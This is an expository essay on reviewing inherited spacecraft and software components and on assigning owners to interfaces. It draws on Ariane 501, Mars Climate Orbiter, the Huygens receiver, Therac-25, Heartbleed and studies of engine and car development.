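Recovering the requirements means finding out what the original designers had to achieve, what they tested and what they took for granted. In *Reuse of Hardware and Software Products*, Lewis and Speece (2010) set out a procedure for the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space programmes. The first two of the procedure's six decision gates concern records. The team checks whether it has complete and valid qualification data for the part. If it doesn't, it estimates whether filling the gaps is worth the time and money. Lewis and Speece advise setting the standard before looking for records, because a team may otherwise quietly lower it to fit whatever it finds.

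The list of differences has to cover more than the design. *Objective Criteria for Heritage Hardware Reuse* (Speece, 2010) begins with five broad questions: whether the design must change, whether the part must perform better, whether the factory will make it differently, whether its environment will be harsher, and whether the new programme imposes stricter controls. The more detailed questions include whether the production line is still active and whether members of the original development team are available. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center also checks for changes in supplier, company ownership and the proportion of time the part operates.

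If the differences do not matter, the team can use the part as it is. Otherwise, Lewis and Speece give it three options. It can relax the new system's requirements, which may have unexpected effects elsewhere in the system. It can keep the part unchanged and qualify it for the new conditions, but then it needs a fallback in case the part fails the tests. Or it can modify the part, but must then design, build and test it to the same standards as a new one, because modifications can interact with existing features in ways that analysis misses.

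European space standards base the amount of testing on a part's history. An unchanged part needs no new qualification if its earlier tests were at least as severe as the new project requires and the same manufacturer still makes it in the same way. If the earlier tests were milder or different, the part needs delta qualification, which means extra tests to cover the gap. A modified part needs delta or full qualification, depending on the modification.

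Goddard decides case by case. The table gives some of the results in Lindsey (2018), in *GSFC Risk Assessment Process for Inherited Items*.

| Inherited item | Accepted on earlier evidence | Further work recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial reaction wheels | Qualification, and the manufacturer's processes, parts and materials | Full functional test, with faulty units returned |
| Spare diode boards | Design reviews, parts and materials | The complete test plan from the previous mission |
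| Mirrors due for reshaping | Earlier approvals of unchanged materials | Updated analyses and new qualification, as for a new design |
| Pressure sensors | Two spares from the previous mission | A ban on transistors from one production batch in new units |
| Spare heat pipes | Parts and materials | More thermal analysis, and no use of one leaking pipe until engineers resolve the leak |

Accepting a commercial product largely on its record saves a lot of work, but it depends on the record staying good. Lewis and Speece describe several programmes that had chosen a reaction wheel with a long flight history when wheels of that type began to fail in orbit, eventually ending one mission. Investigators first blamed the way the failed wheels were mounted, then two years later blamed mainly the installation process and the design. By then some of the programmes were close to launch, and they discovered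 that their wheels differed from the failed ones. In a later assessment of reaction wheels, Goddard recommended checking whether the wheels contained parts from the same batches as components that had already caused trouble.

Finally, the team writes down its reasons, assumptions and remaining risks in what Lewis and Speece call a reuse plan. It must revisit the plan whenever the part or the new system changes, because either change can invalidate the original decision.

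Speece also offers a way to score the comparison from 1 to 9. Experts rate each item on the list for how much evidence exists, how fully the new requirements are defined, how well the part meets them, and how much work remains. An unknown gets a 1, the same as a clear failure, so a team cannot raise the score by leaving a question open. But the overall score can be a simple average, which can hide a failure. If a part completely fails to meet one requirement on a list of 100 items and every other rating is perfect, it still scores 8.98. The average is useful for comparing several old parts early in a project, but a team deciding whether to fly one should look at the lowest ratings.

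### What happened on Ariane flight 501

Ariane 5's first flight, Flight 501, shows what such a review would have had to find. The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement and sent the results to the main computer. The computer then steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. One unit was active, and the other ran as a backup with identical hardware and software. Both were practically the same as the units on Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the inquiry board chaired by Lions (1996), traces the loss of the rocket to the units' software.

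Before launch, each unit determines which way is down and which way is north by measuring gravity and the Earth's rotation. This process, called alignment, is designed for a rocket that is standing still. The unit calculates a value called the horizontal bias, which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number, which can be very large, to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.

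On flight 501 the alignment software was still running about 30 seconds after lift-off, when the horizontal bias became too large to convert. The backup unit shut down, followed about 0.05 seconds later by the active unit, for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the computer ordered a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air broke it up.

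### The decisions behind the failure

The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They examined every operation that might stop the software and found seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, partly because they wanted to use no more than 80 per cent of the computer's capacity. They reasoned that these three had either a physical limit or a large margin of safety.

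Ariane 4's trajectory kept the horizontal bias small while the alignment software was running, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. A reviewer could have exposed the fault by asking what kept the value small and whether that would still hold on the new rocket. However, an outsider would have had difficulty knowing that the question was needed. The code did not refer to any justification for leaving the variables unprotected, and Lions writes that the volume of documentation hid the assumption from external reviewers, though nobody intended this.

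The alignment software was running in flight because of a requirement more than ten years old. If an Ariane 4 countdown stopped in its last few seconds, a full realignment would take at least 45 minutes and the launch team might miss a short launch window. The engineers therefore let alignment continue for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, which gave ground equipment time to take back control and proved useful once, in 1989.

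Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature. The project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. Lions presumed that engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well. It would have been useful to ask whether the new rocket needed each inherited function, and when. If engineers had switched off alignment at lift-off, the conversion would never have received the excessive value.

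JPL's compliance matrix might not have prompted this question, because it starts from the new project's requirements. A function the new project doesn't need has no line in the matrix. To find such a function, engineers also have to check each of the old item's functions for a current requirement that justifies it.

The comparison also omitted the trajectory. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the inertial units' requirements and specification. The supplier tested the units rigorously for environmental factors, even beyond the levels it expected on Ariane 5, but never with the new rocket's countdown and trajectory. It could have done so on the ground by feeding in simulated acceleration signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The board concluded that this test would have exposed the failure.

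A compliance matrix does little to reveal a condition that the new specification leaves out. JPL's procedure guards against this, because NASA lists the mission's flight profile among the topics for a more detailed technical review. Reviewers who asked how Ariane 5's flight profile differed from Ariane 4's would have considered the trajectory even if nobody suspected the alignment software.

The last good opportunity to find the fault was in the system tests, which simulated complete flights. The project originally planned to include the real inertial units and feed them artificial signals, but in 1992 it decided to replace them with software models for four reasons. Engineers considered the units fully qualified on their own. The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough for the navigation software. Simulating failures required a model. The units also worked in steps of 1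 millisecond, while the test facility worked in steps of 6 milliseconds.

Lions and the board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the decision was risky. They thought engineers could have shown the precision of the guidance by analysis and computer simulation, and used the system test to check whether the real equipment worked together. The units' qualification had also never covered Ariane 5's trajectory, which weakened the claim that they were fully qualified. The system testers relied on the equipment tests to cover the units, but the equipment testers had followed a specification that left out the trajectory. A reviewer could have found the gap by asking which test had put the real unit through the new flight.

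This is probably why the European Space Agency's corrective actions, described in its *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report*, include deliberate overlap between successive tests. Overlap costs more, but it makes a mistaken belief about what an earlier test covered less likely to leave something untested.

The rocket might have survived the faulty conversion if the units had kept sending their best estimates. Their specification instead required the processor to shut down after any exception (an error that interrupts the software). Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware fault, because the backup is unlikely to have the same fault at the same moment. But both units ran the same software, so shutting down was useless against a design error. Asking whether one cause could disable both units would have revealed this weakness, whichever variable caused the error.

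### Whether a review would have caught it

These questions are easy to write once the cause is known. Ariane 5 had already gone through reviews at every level, involving all the major partners and outside experts, and the reviewers had resolved thousands of other problems.

*Put it in the contract*, a paper on Ariane, argued that a formally stated condition in the reused code would have revealed the mismatch immediately. *Critique of "Put it in the contract: The lessons of Ariane"* replies that a chain of events would have had to go right. Someone would have had to write the condition down correctly, and the developers might not have bothered because they thought an excessive value was improbable.

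This objection applies to any review that relies on written assumptions, since engineers rarely record what they consider obvious, but it applies less to a test with the new trajectory. Testers would not have needed to know about the horizontal bias or suspect the alignment function, because the units would have shut down during the test. After the accident, the board reproduced the failure by running the inertial software on a computer with the actual trajectory.

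The inquiry board therefore recommended closer review as well as better testing. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes proposals to review all flight software for implicit assumptions, check the range of every variable, and tell reviewers about any restrictions on the use of equipment. The board wanted engineers to give the documents that justify decisions as much attention as the code, and outside reviewers to examine the substance of arguments instead of checking that verifications had been done.

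Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, argued in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the board had wrongly blamed software engineering. The conversion routine did what its specification required. How fast the rocket moves sideways is a matter of physics, and programmers have no special knowledge of it. In his view, the error was that nobody had asked a flight engineer for the range of possible values on Ariane 5 and passed the answer to the people choosing the size of the variable.

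Le Lann's account differs from the board's partly in terminology, since the board also criticised the specification and the missing trajectory data. But his version affects who attends the review, because even excellent programmers could examine the inherited code for weeks without knowing how fast Ariane 5 would be moving 30 seconds after lift-off.

Le Lann also warned that success on the next two flights would not show that the on-board computing system was correct, because nobody had fully specified the problem it was supposed to solve. He proposed proving mathematically that a system's design meets its requirements before anyone builds it. His research group was developing such a method, and he acknowledged that these methods were too recent for Ariane's engineers to be blamed for not using them. A proof would also have depended on someone supplying the right trajectory.

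### Epsilon-6 and Therac-25

Japan lost the sixth Epsilon, a small launcher, in October 2022. Propellant had leaked past the seal of a diaphragm, a flexible barrier inside a tank on the second stage. The tank supplied the thrusters that control the rocket's orientation. According to MEXT's *Conclusion of the Epsilon Launch Vehicle No.6 Failure Investigation* (2023), the failure occurred partly because engineers had adopted the tank as a flight-demonstrated product with limited verification.

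A team following the Aerospace Corporation's procedure would have had to show what the tank's earlier qualification covered before accepting it. The term "flight-demonstrated" means that the product has worked in flight, but does not specify under what conditions, or whether the latest unit left the factory in the same state as the earlier ones. When MEXT closed the Epsilon case, it was still investigating the failure of the first H3 flight and planned to consider whether the two failures had a common background.

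The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. Its software included code from earlier Therac machines. One of these, the Therac-20, had independent hardware interlocks, devices that block the beam when the machine is in a dangerous state. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software for safety. After the accidents, a physicist found that the Therac-20 had one of the same software faults, but its hardware protection had kept the fault from injuring anyone.

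The fault was therefore latent in the old machine, and the Therac-20's safety record depended on both the software and the interlocks. This differs from Ariane 4, where the unprotected conversion was harmless because the value stayed small. On the Therac-20, the error could occur, but the interlocks stopped it from causing harm. Reviewers of a part like this need to ask what else in the old system protected against its faults, and whether the new system still has that protection. Lewis and Speece include interlocks in their checklist of differences to look for in reused software.

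### Why these reviews fail

Engineers usually record what they decided more carefully than why. NASA notes that the Mars Observer project did not fully understand the methods its fault-management software had taken from a military weather satellite programme. Even the design documents can be misleading. In one of Lewis and Speece's anonymous cases, a programme planned to reuse some circuit boards with very little engineering work, because their specification suggested that they would simply plug in. But the drawings were full of marked corrections that made the designs unusable for the new programme, and the redesign caused severe delays and extra cost.

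The people who could supply the missing reasons may have left. Another programme kept a ground model of its satellite hardware for trying out design changes. A change that seemed to improve performance on the model made it worse on the flight hardware. More than ten years earlier, the original designer had built the model with representative rather than identical hardware and judged that the difference did not matter. The engineer who inherited the model did not know about the difference. The customer eventually accepted a satellite that performed somewhat worse than intended.

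Information about faults also gets lost between projects. Several spacecraft used flight software from the same original mission. That mission's engineers found that a protective routine could detect stopped tasks but did not restart them. They corrected their own software but did not tell two of the missions that had copied it. Other teams then copied the software from those two missions, and some heard about the correction only informally. Two of the seven missions flew without the correction, and one of them nearly ended as a result. A team that reviewed the original software's failure history before the discovery would not have found this fault.

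A team may also hold the review at the wrong time. Speece points out that projects typically decide to reuse a part before they have finished the requirements, so there may be little to compare the part with. But Lewis and Speece observe that if a project waits, fallback options become less attractive with every milestone, and once a contract is in place, people tend to see extra qualification tests as an unwelcome expansion of the work. The only way around this is to compare early and repeat the comparison as the requirements settle, as JPL recommended after Mars Observer.

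Under JPL's procedure, the review board's recommendations are only advisory. The manager responsible for the work has to answer them in writing, and usually the next level of management approves the answers. The Aerospace Corporation's example gives its independent board a similar role. This leaves the decision with the people responsible for the project, but a manager can reject a correct warning if a superior agrees.

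### The risk of changing a part that works

Engineers also have a good reason to leave an old part alone even when they find a difference. When Goddard first tried to make vendors meet its own requirements, its chief safety and mission assurance engineer, Jesse Leitner, concluded that Goddard was often increasing the risk. He told NASA that the changes affected products that had been "working fine". A standard product that a vendor alters for one customer loses the record that made it attractive. In the NASA studies, heavily modified software modules had about as many faults as new ones, which also supports his view.

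Even a small change can be dangerous. In a test of an American missile interceptor, the part meant to hit the target failed to separate from its booster because a pin had broken. Lewis and Speece trace the break to excessive vibration after a subcontractor removed a piece of insulating foam to make the system easier to monitor. The subcontractor had classed the change as minor, so neither the main contractor nor the customer reviewed it.

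Corrections can have the same effect. Four programmes had bought radio transmitters from a vendor with a long and reliable record. One programme noticed a slight change in a transmitter's performance. Engineers opened it and found a cracked cable and some parts coated with pure tin, which can grow fine whiskers that cause short circuits. A supplier further down the chain had switched from tin-lead to pure tin. All four programmes removed and reworked their transmitters, and in several cases the rework caused other problems.

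An invented example shows when it is better to leave a part alone. Suppose an unsuitable part is certain to fail in its new use. Modifying the part makes it suitable but has a 3 per cent chance of introducing another fatal fault. A test would detect nine out of ten unsuitable parts without damaging the part or wrongly flagging suitable ones.

| Policy | Chance of failure if 10% of such parts are unsuitable | Chance of failure if 1% are unsuitable |
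|---|---|---|
| Use the part unchanged and untested | 10% | 1% |
| Modify every part | 3% | 3% |
| Test, and modify only if the test reveals a problem | 1.3% | 0.13% |

If only 1 per cent of inherited parts are unsuitable, a rule requiring modification would triple the risk, which is Leitner's point. If 10 per cent are unsuitable, leaving them all alone is the worst policy. Testing first is much better in both cases. The risk of changing a working part is therefore a poor reason not to examine it. This applied to the H3 exciter, and Ariane's engineers could also have run the new trajectory through the inertial units without changing any code.

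Some examinations carry risk, such as those that require engineers to take a sealed unit apart. When a test finds a problem, the team still has to choose between known and unknown dangers. When Goddard found that some metal parts for its spare heat pipes were outside their permitted dimensions, Lindsey recommended analysing whether this mattered and then using or discarding the parts, rather than machining them again, which might create new problems.

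The case for leaving the Ariane software unchanged was weaker than it seemed. Removing the alignment function after lift-off would have meant maintaining and testing a version different from Ariane 4's, but even the unchanged code behaved differently on the new trajectory, which gave it values it had never handled. Le Lann asked what good bug-free software is if it does not do what the new system needs. He thought that an unneeded program should be easy to remove from well-separated software, and that if it was hard to remove on Ariane, that was itself a flaw.

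### What Mars Phoenix learned

Phoenix, a NASA lander launched to Mars in 2007, inherited an unusually large share of its design and hardware from earlier Mars projects. The team held inheritance reviews for the whole system and for each subsystem, and used a checklist of acceptance criteria to decide whether each subsystem was fit to fly. NASA's *Inheritance Review of the Mars Phoenix Flight System* (2007) found this format adequate for reducing risk within the project's technical and budgetary limits, and suggested it as a model for other missions that inherit a lot of equipment.

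NASA published this lesson in December 2007, while Phoenix was still on its way to Mars, so NASA was judging the reviews before it knew whether the landing would succeed. The spacecraft landed successfully the following May. One landing is weak evidence for a review method, since a largely inherited lander might have succeeded with poorer reviews, but it shows that a mission can rely on extensive reuse and succeed.

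The Phoenix lesson also advises projects to plan carefully how they will collect, analyse and archive records of where each system and subsystem came from. Later teams get part of the benefit, since they may want to reuse the equipment after its designers have moved on. A project with a tight budget has little reason to pay for this work unless it is required to.

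## Giving every interface an owner

An inheritance review examines one part at a time, so two parts can each pass and still fail together because nobody checked the connection between them.

### Why connections lack reviewers

A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 parts make 45 pairs and 100 parts make 4,950. Most pairs have no connection that matters, but somebody has to work out which ones do. Project managers assign teams, budgets and contracts part by part. A pump has a team, a budget and a manager who must explain any failure. The interface between the pump and the valve next to it often has none of these, and each team can reasonably regard it as the other's job.

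Reuse can make this worse. When a part is new, the teams on either side have to discuss how it will connect. An inherited part already has a drawing of its connections and has worked before, so the teams have less reason to meet. But an old connection can take on a new role, as when MCAS began to move the stabiliser in response to the 737's unchanged angle-of-attack sensors.

### Communication that follows the old design

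*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) offers a theory of why experienced firms miss such changes. It distinguishes knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they work together, called architectural knowledge. An architectural innovation changes the connections between components but keeps the basic idea behind each one. For example, a company that makes large ceiling fans could build a portable fan from the same kinds of motor, blade and control, but the motor size, blade dimensions and housing weight would affect one another in new ways.

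Once an industry settles on a standard design, its firms stop reconsidering how the parts fit together and concentrate on improving each part. Architectural knowledge then survives mainly as habit. At a fan manufacturer, the motor and blade designers meet every week because their parts affect each other. The control designers learn to ask about the motor's torque and ignore its materials. Engineers who want a quieter fan start with the connection that usually causes the noise. Henderson and Clark call these habits communication channels, information filters and problem-solving strategies. These habits save a great deal of time, and people follow them without much thought.

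The habits become a problem when the connections between components change. Engineers notice a new kind of motor much more easily than a new interaction between a familiar motor and a familiar blade. The motor and blade designers keep meeting, but they may discuss the wrong things until the product fails. In the 1970s, one carmaker's engineers designed a bonnet in a stronger steel that allowed thinner panels. They used their traditional methods, which had always worked with ordinary steel, although nobody quite knew why. In tests, the bonnet resonated with the engine.

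Henderson and Clark tested the theory on makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. They collected data on every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The industry went through four architectural innovations, and each time the leading firm lost its position.

Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. These machines press a patterned mask against the wafer, which can damage both. A proximity aligner avoids the damage by holding the mask slightly above the wafer. It has the same main components, but the mechanism that sets the gap has to be far more accurate. That accuracy depends partly on how the mechanism connects to the rest of the machine.

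Kasper made only slight changes to its existing gap mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, the company blamed errors in wafer processing, which it believed had caused most of the trouble with contact aligners. When Canon introduced a better proximity aligner, a team at Kasper examined it and called it a copy of their own. The team had judged it by the criteria for contact aligners, so Canon's redesigned gap mechanism did not seem important to them. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

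Kasper also had trouble with automatic alignment, high-volume manufacturing and rapid turnover in top management. Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it had several architectural innovations, and the failures they describe are commercial. Their history makes it plausible that a firm can overlook a changed connection between familiar parts, but it cannot show how many a typical project overlooks.

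### Interfaces and conversations in a jet-engine project

*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) counted them in one project, Pratt & Whitney's development of the PW4098. This large aircraft engine was derived from an earlier model and had 54 components, each with its own design team.

The researchers asked experienced engineers which components depended on which others for space, structural support, material, energy or information. Dependence can run in only one direction, so the 54 components had 54 × 53, or 2,862, possible interfaces. The engineers identified 569. The researchers then asked the teams which other teams they had gone to for technical information during detailed design, and compared the two sets of answers.

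| | Teams communicated directly | Teams did not |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers had identified an interface | 349 | 220 |
| Engineers had not identified an interface | 74 | 2,219 |

The teams therefore had no direct communication about 39 per cent of the known interfaces. The figure was 52 per cent where the two components belonged to different groups, such as the fan and the turbine.

Some of these gaps were harmless, because teams in the same group often got the information through a third team. These teams also missed more of their weak interfaces (47 per cent) than their strong ones (28 per cent). Between groups, however, Sosa and colleagues found no evidence that stronger interfaces were more likely to get the attention they needed. Engineers confirmed in later interviews that they had mistaken many strong interfaces between groups for weak ones.

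Missing a weak interface typically reduced performance or durability very slightly, although this can still add to repair costs over an engine's 25-to-30-year life. Two missed strong interfaces caused major setbacks. One led to excessive loads that badly damaged hardware in early tests, and the company had to redesign components and rebuild test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component. Nobody discovered the problem until the first engines had entered service, so it cost much more to correct.

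Because the engine was a derivative, many parts were supposed to keep their relative positions, but the loads and heat passing between them still changed. Teams in the same group noticed these changes because they worked closely together, while teams in different groups had fewer chances to find out. A reviewer who checked only that the old parts still fitted together would also have missed the changes.

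The 74 conversations without a known interface were often useful. One turbine team realised that a test planned for the fan would send high loads through the whole engine, and arranged to meet a fan team. Some of the conversations concerned critical interfaces that even experts who knew the engine well had left off their list of 569.

Sosa and colleagues claim only an association between interfaces and communication, and they studied one project at one company. They did not record what happened at each of the 220 neglected interfaces, so the study cannot show how much more likely a fault is when two teams do not talk.

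### Coordination gaps and car repairs

*The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality* (Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani, 2010) relates communication during vehicle development at a major car company to later faults, using warranty repairs to measure quality.

Hopp had planned to survey the engineers, according to an article in Reliable Plant, a trade publication. But the design work had begun up to five years earlier, and many of the engineers had changed jobs or left. The company thought that studying emails and phone records would be too intrusive. The researchers instead used engineering change orders, which record the steps in designing each part. From these they worked out how the vehicle's subsystems were connected and which engineers had communicated. They say a subsystem has a coordination deficit when its engineers communicated too little to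 match its connections.

They also gave each subsystem a centrality score for how well connected it was to the rest of the vehicle. For the 2005 model year, the part of their equation that depends on centrality, x, was

3.78x − 6.07x²

This rises until x = 3.78/(2 × 6.07), or 0.311, and then falls. When the researchers divided the subsystems into ten groups by centrality, the peak was in the seventh. So, other things being equal, the subsystems with the most repairs were somewhat more connected than average, but not among the most connected.

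Hopp's explanation is that everyone expects a highly connected system to be difficult and gives it plenty of attention, while a simple system needs little coordination. Systems in between need a lot of coordination but don't appear to. H3's payload support structure similarly got little scrutiny because engineers thought the risks elsewhere were greater.

The pattern appeared again in 3,159 observations for the 2006 model year, with a peak at about 0.36. Gokpinar and colleagues report that the downward curve was significant at the 1 per cent level, but their published coefficient of −4.13 and standard error of 1.88 support only about the 3 per cent level. The evidence for the curve in 2006 is therefore weaker than they claim, though it still agrees with the 2005 result.

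Subsystems with larger coordination deficits also had slightly more warranty incidents. The coefficients imply that a subsystem one standard deviation above average in coordination deficit had about 4 per cent more incidents than the average subsystem. For the proportion of new parts, the equivalent figure is about 11 per cent. New parts were still the stronger warning sign, as in the software studies, so a team that starts examining interfaces should keep examining new parts.

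These figures do not prove that poor communication caused the repairs, because a subsystem that is hard to design may both need more coordination than it gets and break more often. The effects of coordination deficit and centrality are also hard to distinguish, since the two were correlated at 0.52 and tested in separate models. Change orders miss conversations that left no record.

Hopp estimates that inadequate communication causes roughly 20 per cent of design problems. Managers told the researchers that about 40 per cent of quality problems come from design, so inadequate communication would cause about 8 per cent of all quality problems. If that is right, coordination is worth improving, but poor communication is far from the main cause of faults in cars.

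### The units on Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 because two organisations used different units for the same quantity. Lockheed Martin had built the spacecraft and some of the ground software, and JPL navigated the spacecraft.

The spacecraft used spinning wheels to control which way it faced. Sunlight pressing on its solar panel gradually made the wheels spin faster, so the spacecraft had to fire small thrusters from time to time to slow them. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. Lockheed Martin's software calculated the impulse of each firing, which is its force multiplied by its duration, and put the result in a file for JPL's navigators.

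The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software produced pound-seconds. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so JPL's software treated each push as less than a quarter of its real size. The navigators could not easily detect the error from the spacecraft's radio signal, because the signal mainly showed motion towards or away from Earth and most pushes were sideways.

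The error came partly from software that Lockheed Martin had adapted from an earlier orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor. Engineers from the company later explained that the old program had converted the units correctly, but the conversion was part of an equation and wasn't clearly labeled. The developers left it out when they updated the equation for a different thruster.

The navigators also expected the thrusters to fire rarely, because they had on Mars Global Surveyor. That spacecraft had solar panels on both sides, so the pressure of sunlight largely balanced out. Mars Climate Orbiter had a panel on only one side, and its thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as expected. The error might have been tolerable on the earlier mission, but on this one it accumulated over many firings.

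JPL's specification required metric units, and JPL apparently assumed that the files followed it. Lockheed Martin supplied the files but did not navigate by them, so the wrong units caused it no immediate difficulty. NASA's mishap investigation board found no sign that anyone had tested the software from end to end against the specification. Such a test would have required someone to check what one organisation did with the other's data, and neither had clearly given anyone that job.

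The navigators noticed that something was wrong. During the first months of the flight, formatting errors made the files unusable, so they relied on emails from Lockheed Martin about when the thrusters had fired. The files became usable in April 1999, and within about a week the figures looked too small. The navigators pursued this informally and by email, but did not file a report in the project's formal anomaly system, which would have kept the discrepancy on record until somebody resolved it.

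The last course correction was supposed to bring the spacecraft within about 226 kilometres of the surface. In the final week, the navigators' estimates fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and in the last day to about 110. Engineers thought the spacecraft could survive at 80. They had discussed another correction but did not prepare or make one. Later calculations put the actual altitude at about 57 kilometres.

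A named owner for the file might have changed this outcome in April, when five months remained to find the cause. The navigators had evidence of a discrepancy and Lockheed Martin had the code that would have explained it, but nobody had the specific task of checking one against the other.

Besides ownership, the board criticised the navigation team's staffing, training and lack of familiarity with the spacecraft. *Utilization of Dependency Structure Matrix Analysis* (Brady, 2002) reports that the board then reviewed eight earlier failure investigations and found the same themes in many of them, including inadequate reviews, insufficient testing and poor communication. These themes are so broad that investigators could probably find them in many successful projects too. The missing end-to-end test is a more useful finding, because a project can check before launch whether someone has run it.

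### The Huygens receiver

Engineers almost didn't notice a fault in the radio link between two other spacecraft until it was too late. NASA's Cassini orbiter, launched in 1997, carried the European probe Huygens to Saturn. Huygens was to descend through the atmosphere of Titan, Saturn's largest moon, and send its data to Cassini, which would relay it to Earth.

In *How Lack of Information Sharing Jeopardized the NASA/ESA Cassini/Huygens Mission to Saturn*, White describes a flaw in Cassini's receiver. When a transmitter and a receiver move relative to each other, the frequency of the signal changes, which is called the Doppler effect. On the planned trajectory, this effect would shift the signal by about 38 kilohertz. The receiver could follow the shift in the carrier, the radio wave that carries the data, but it could not adjust to the change that the same motion caused in the rate at which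 the data arrived.

The data rate changed by only about 19 parts in a million, the ratio of the 38-kilohertz shift to the carrier frequency of about 2 gigahertz. The receiver divided the incoming signal into 8,192 pieces a second, so its timing would slip by about 0.16 of a piece each second. If it kept to its original timing, it would be a whole piece out after about six seconds. The descent would last two and a half hours, and the scrambled data would be impossible to recover.

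The Italian company Alenia Spazio, which built the radio system, had reused timing features from satellites in Earth orbit, where Doppler shifts are much smaller. White writes that the company regarded NASA as a competitor and did not give JPL the full specifications. The engineers who knew Cassini's trajectory therefore could not check it against the receiver's limits.

Secrecy was only part of the problem, because a realistic test could have revealed the fault without anyone seeing the specifications. The agencies tested both spacecraft before launch, but never with the Doppler shift they would meet at Titan. They decided against a full radio test because of the cost of taking the spacecraft apart and certifying them again. A minor change to the receiver's built-in software would have corrected the fault before launch, but nobody could change that software afterwards.

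Claudio Sollazzo, who managed ground operations for ESA, was uneasy about the untested link. He asked Boris Smeds, an engineer with radio experience, to find a way to test it in flight. Smeds spent six months planning a test in which a station on Earth would imitate Huygens's signal, including the expected Doppler shift. Some colleagues thought the test was unnecessary, but Sollazzo and the project scientist supported it.

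On the first day, some of the data came back corrupted, and signal strength did not explain it. Smeds suspected the Doppler shift, but his test plan did not include an unshifted signal for comparison. He rewrote the plan overnight, cutting the remaining tests by 60 per cent to make time to send one. The unshifted signal came through without the same corruption. Other engineers still doubted the diagnosis, and it took seven more months of tests to convince ESA.

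ESA told NASA about the problem in late 2000, and a group of 40 people looked for a solution. They could not correct the receiver, so they changed Cassini's trajectory to reduce the Doppler shift. Huygens landed on Titan in January 2005 and returned its data over one of its two radio channels. The other channel was lost because nobody had commanded Cassini's receiver for it to switch on, an omission that years of work on the link's Doppler fault had not prevented.

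White relies heavily on one magazine article by James Oberg, and nobody can know whether JPL would have spotted the fault in the specifications. The in-flight test is stronger evidence. Smeds found the problem by sending a realistic signal across the whole link, but even a careful tester can easily leave out a necessary comparison, as he did in his first plan.

### A library with too many users to have an owner

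It can also be unclear who is responsible for checking what at an interface. This was part of the problem with Heartbleed, a vulnerability in the OpenSSL library disclosed in April 2014. The library is free, and most operators of websites that relied on it had no part in writing or reviewing it.

The flaw was in a function called a heartbeat, which keeps a connection open. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the site's private keys.

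Neither the contributor who wrote the function nor the OpenSSL developer who reviewed and accepted it at the end of 2011 noticed the error. The function was new code in an old and trusted library. Many sites that updated OpenSSL became vulnerable through a function they did not need, while sites that kept an older version were safe from this flaw. Asking whether the system needed the function would have been a useful check, as it would have been for the alignment software on Ariane 5.

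At the time of disclosure, about half a million secure websites were thought to be vulnerable. OpenSSL had one developer working on it full-time, and its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. If each site's operator had paid for one minute of an expert's time, the library would have had more than 8,000 extra hours of review.

However, each operator had a reason not to pay for a thorough review, which would have cost a single company a great deal but benefited every user. Operators could also easily assume that experts had already examined such an important library closely. Nobody surveyed them about their assumptions, but presumably few of them examined the code. After the disclosure, a group of large technology companies began to fund OpenSSL and other widely used projects through the Linux Foundation, which gave some of the responsibility to people with the money to act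 on it.

### Making someone responsible

The usual remedy starts with an interface matrix, a table in which engineers list every part along the top and down the side, then mark each cell where one part depends on another. Brady adds scores for the strength of each dependence and the risk of each component's technology, and applies the method to seven spacecraft projects, including Mars Climate Orbiter. Integration readiness levels, which rate how far engineers have demonstrated each connection, can supplement these scores.

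Each marked cell then needs one named owner. Naming a person from each side repeats the original problem, because each can assume the other has done the check. The owner needs authority to get information from both teams and to delay acceptance of either part. If the parts come from different companies, the contract has to give the owner access to the specifications, or commercial secrecy may make the job impossible.

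The owner keeps an interface control document, which records what the two sides have agreed. Neither side may change it alone. Someone outside both teams then tests the connection, because an outsider is less likely to share the teams' assumptions. A realistic test can reveal a mismatch that nobody thought to write down. The table shows what this might have meant for the three failures.

| Interface | What the document should specify | What an outsider should test |
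|---|---|---|
| Thruster file for Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators | Units, direction and time of each impulse | Whether a firing of known size produces the right change of course in the navigation software |
| Radio link from Huygens to Cassini | Range of carrier frequencies and data rates during the descent | Whether data arrive intact at the largest expected Doppler shift, and with no shift |
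| OpenSSL in a website's server | Which functions the site needs, and who reviews changes to them | Whether a message with a false length gets a reply |

Pratt & Whitney adopted part of this approach after the jet-engine study. For its next engine, the company created or expanded teams to take responsibility for critical interfaces between groups. One team covered the loads that would spread through the engine if a fan blade broke off. Sosa and colleagues do not report whether these teams reduced the number of faults.

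### The cost, and the danger of paperwork

For a product like that engine, the work looks manageable. Its 54 components make 1,431 pairs. If engineers spent ten minutes on each pair deciding whether they connect, and eight hours on each of the 569 interfaces, the total would be about 4,800 hours, or between two and three years of one engineer's time, on a project with 60 teams. Realistic tests would add to that total, and owners would have to repeat some of the work whenever the design changed.

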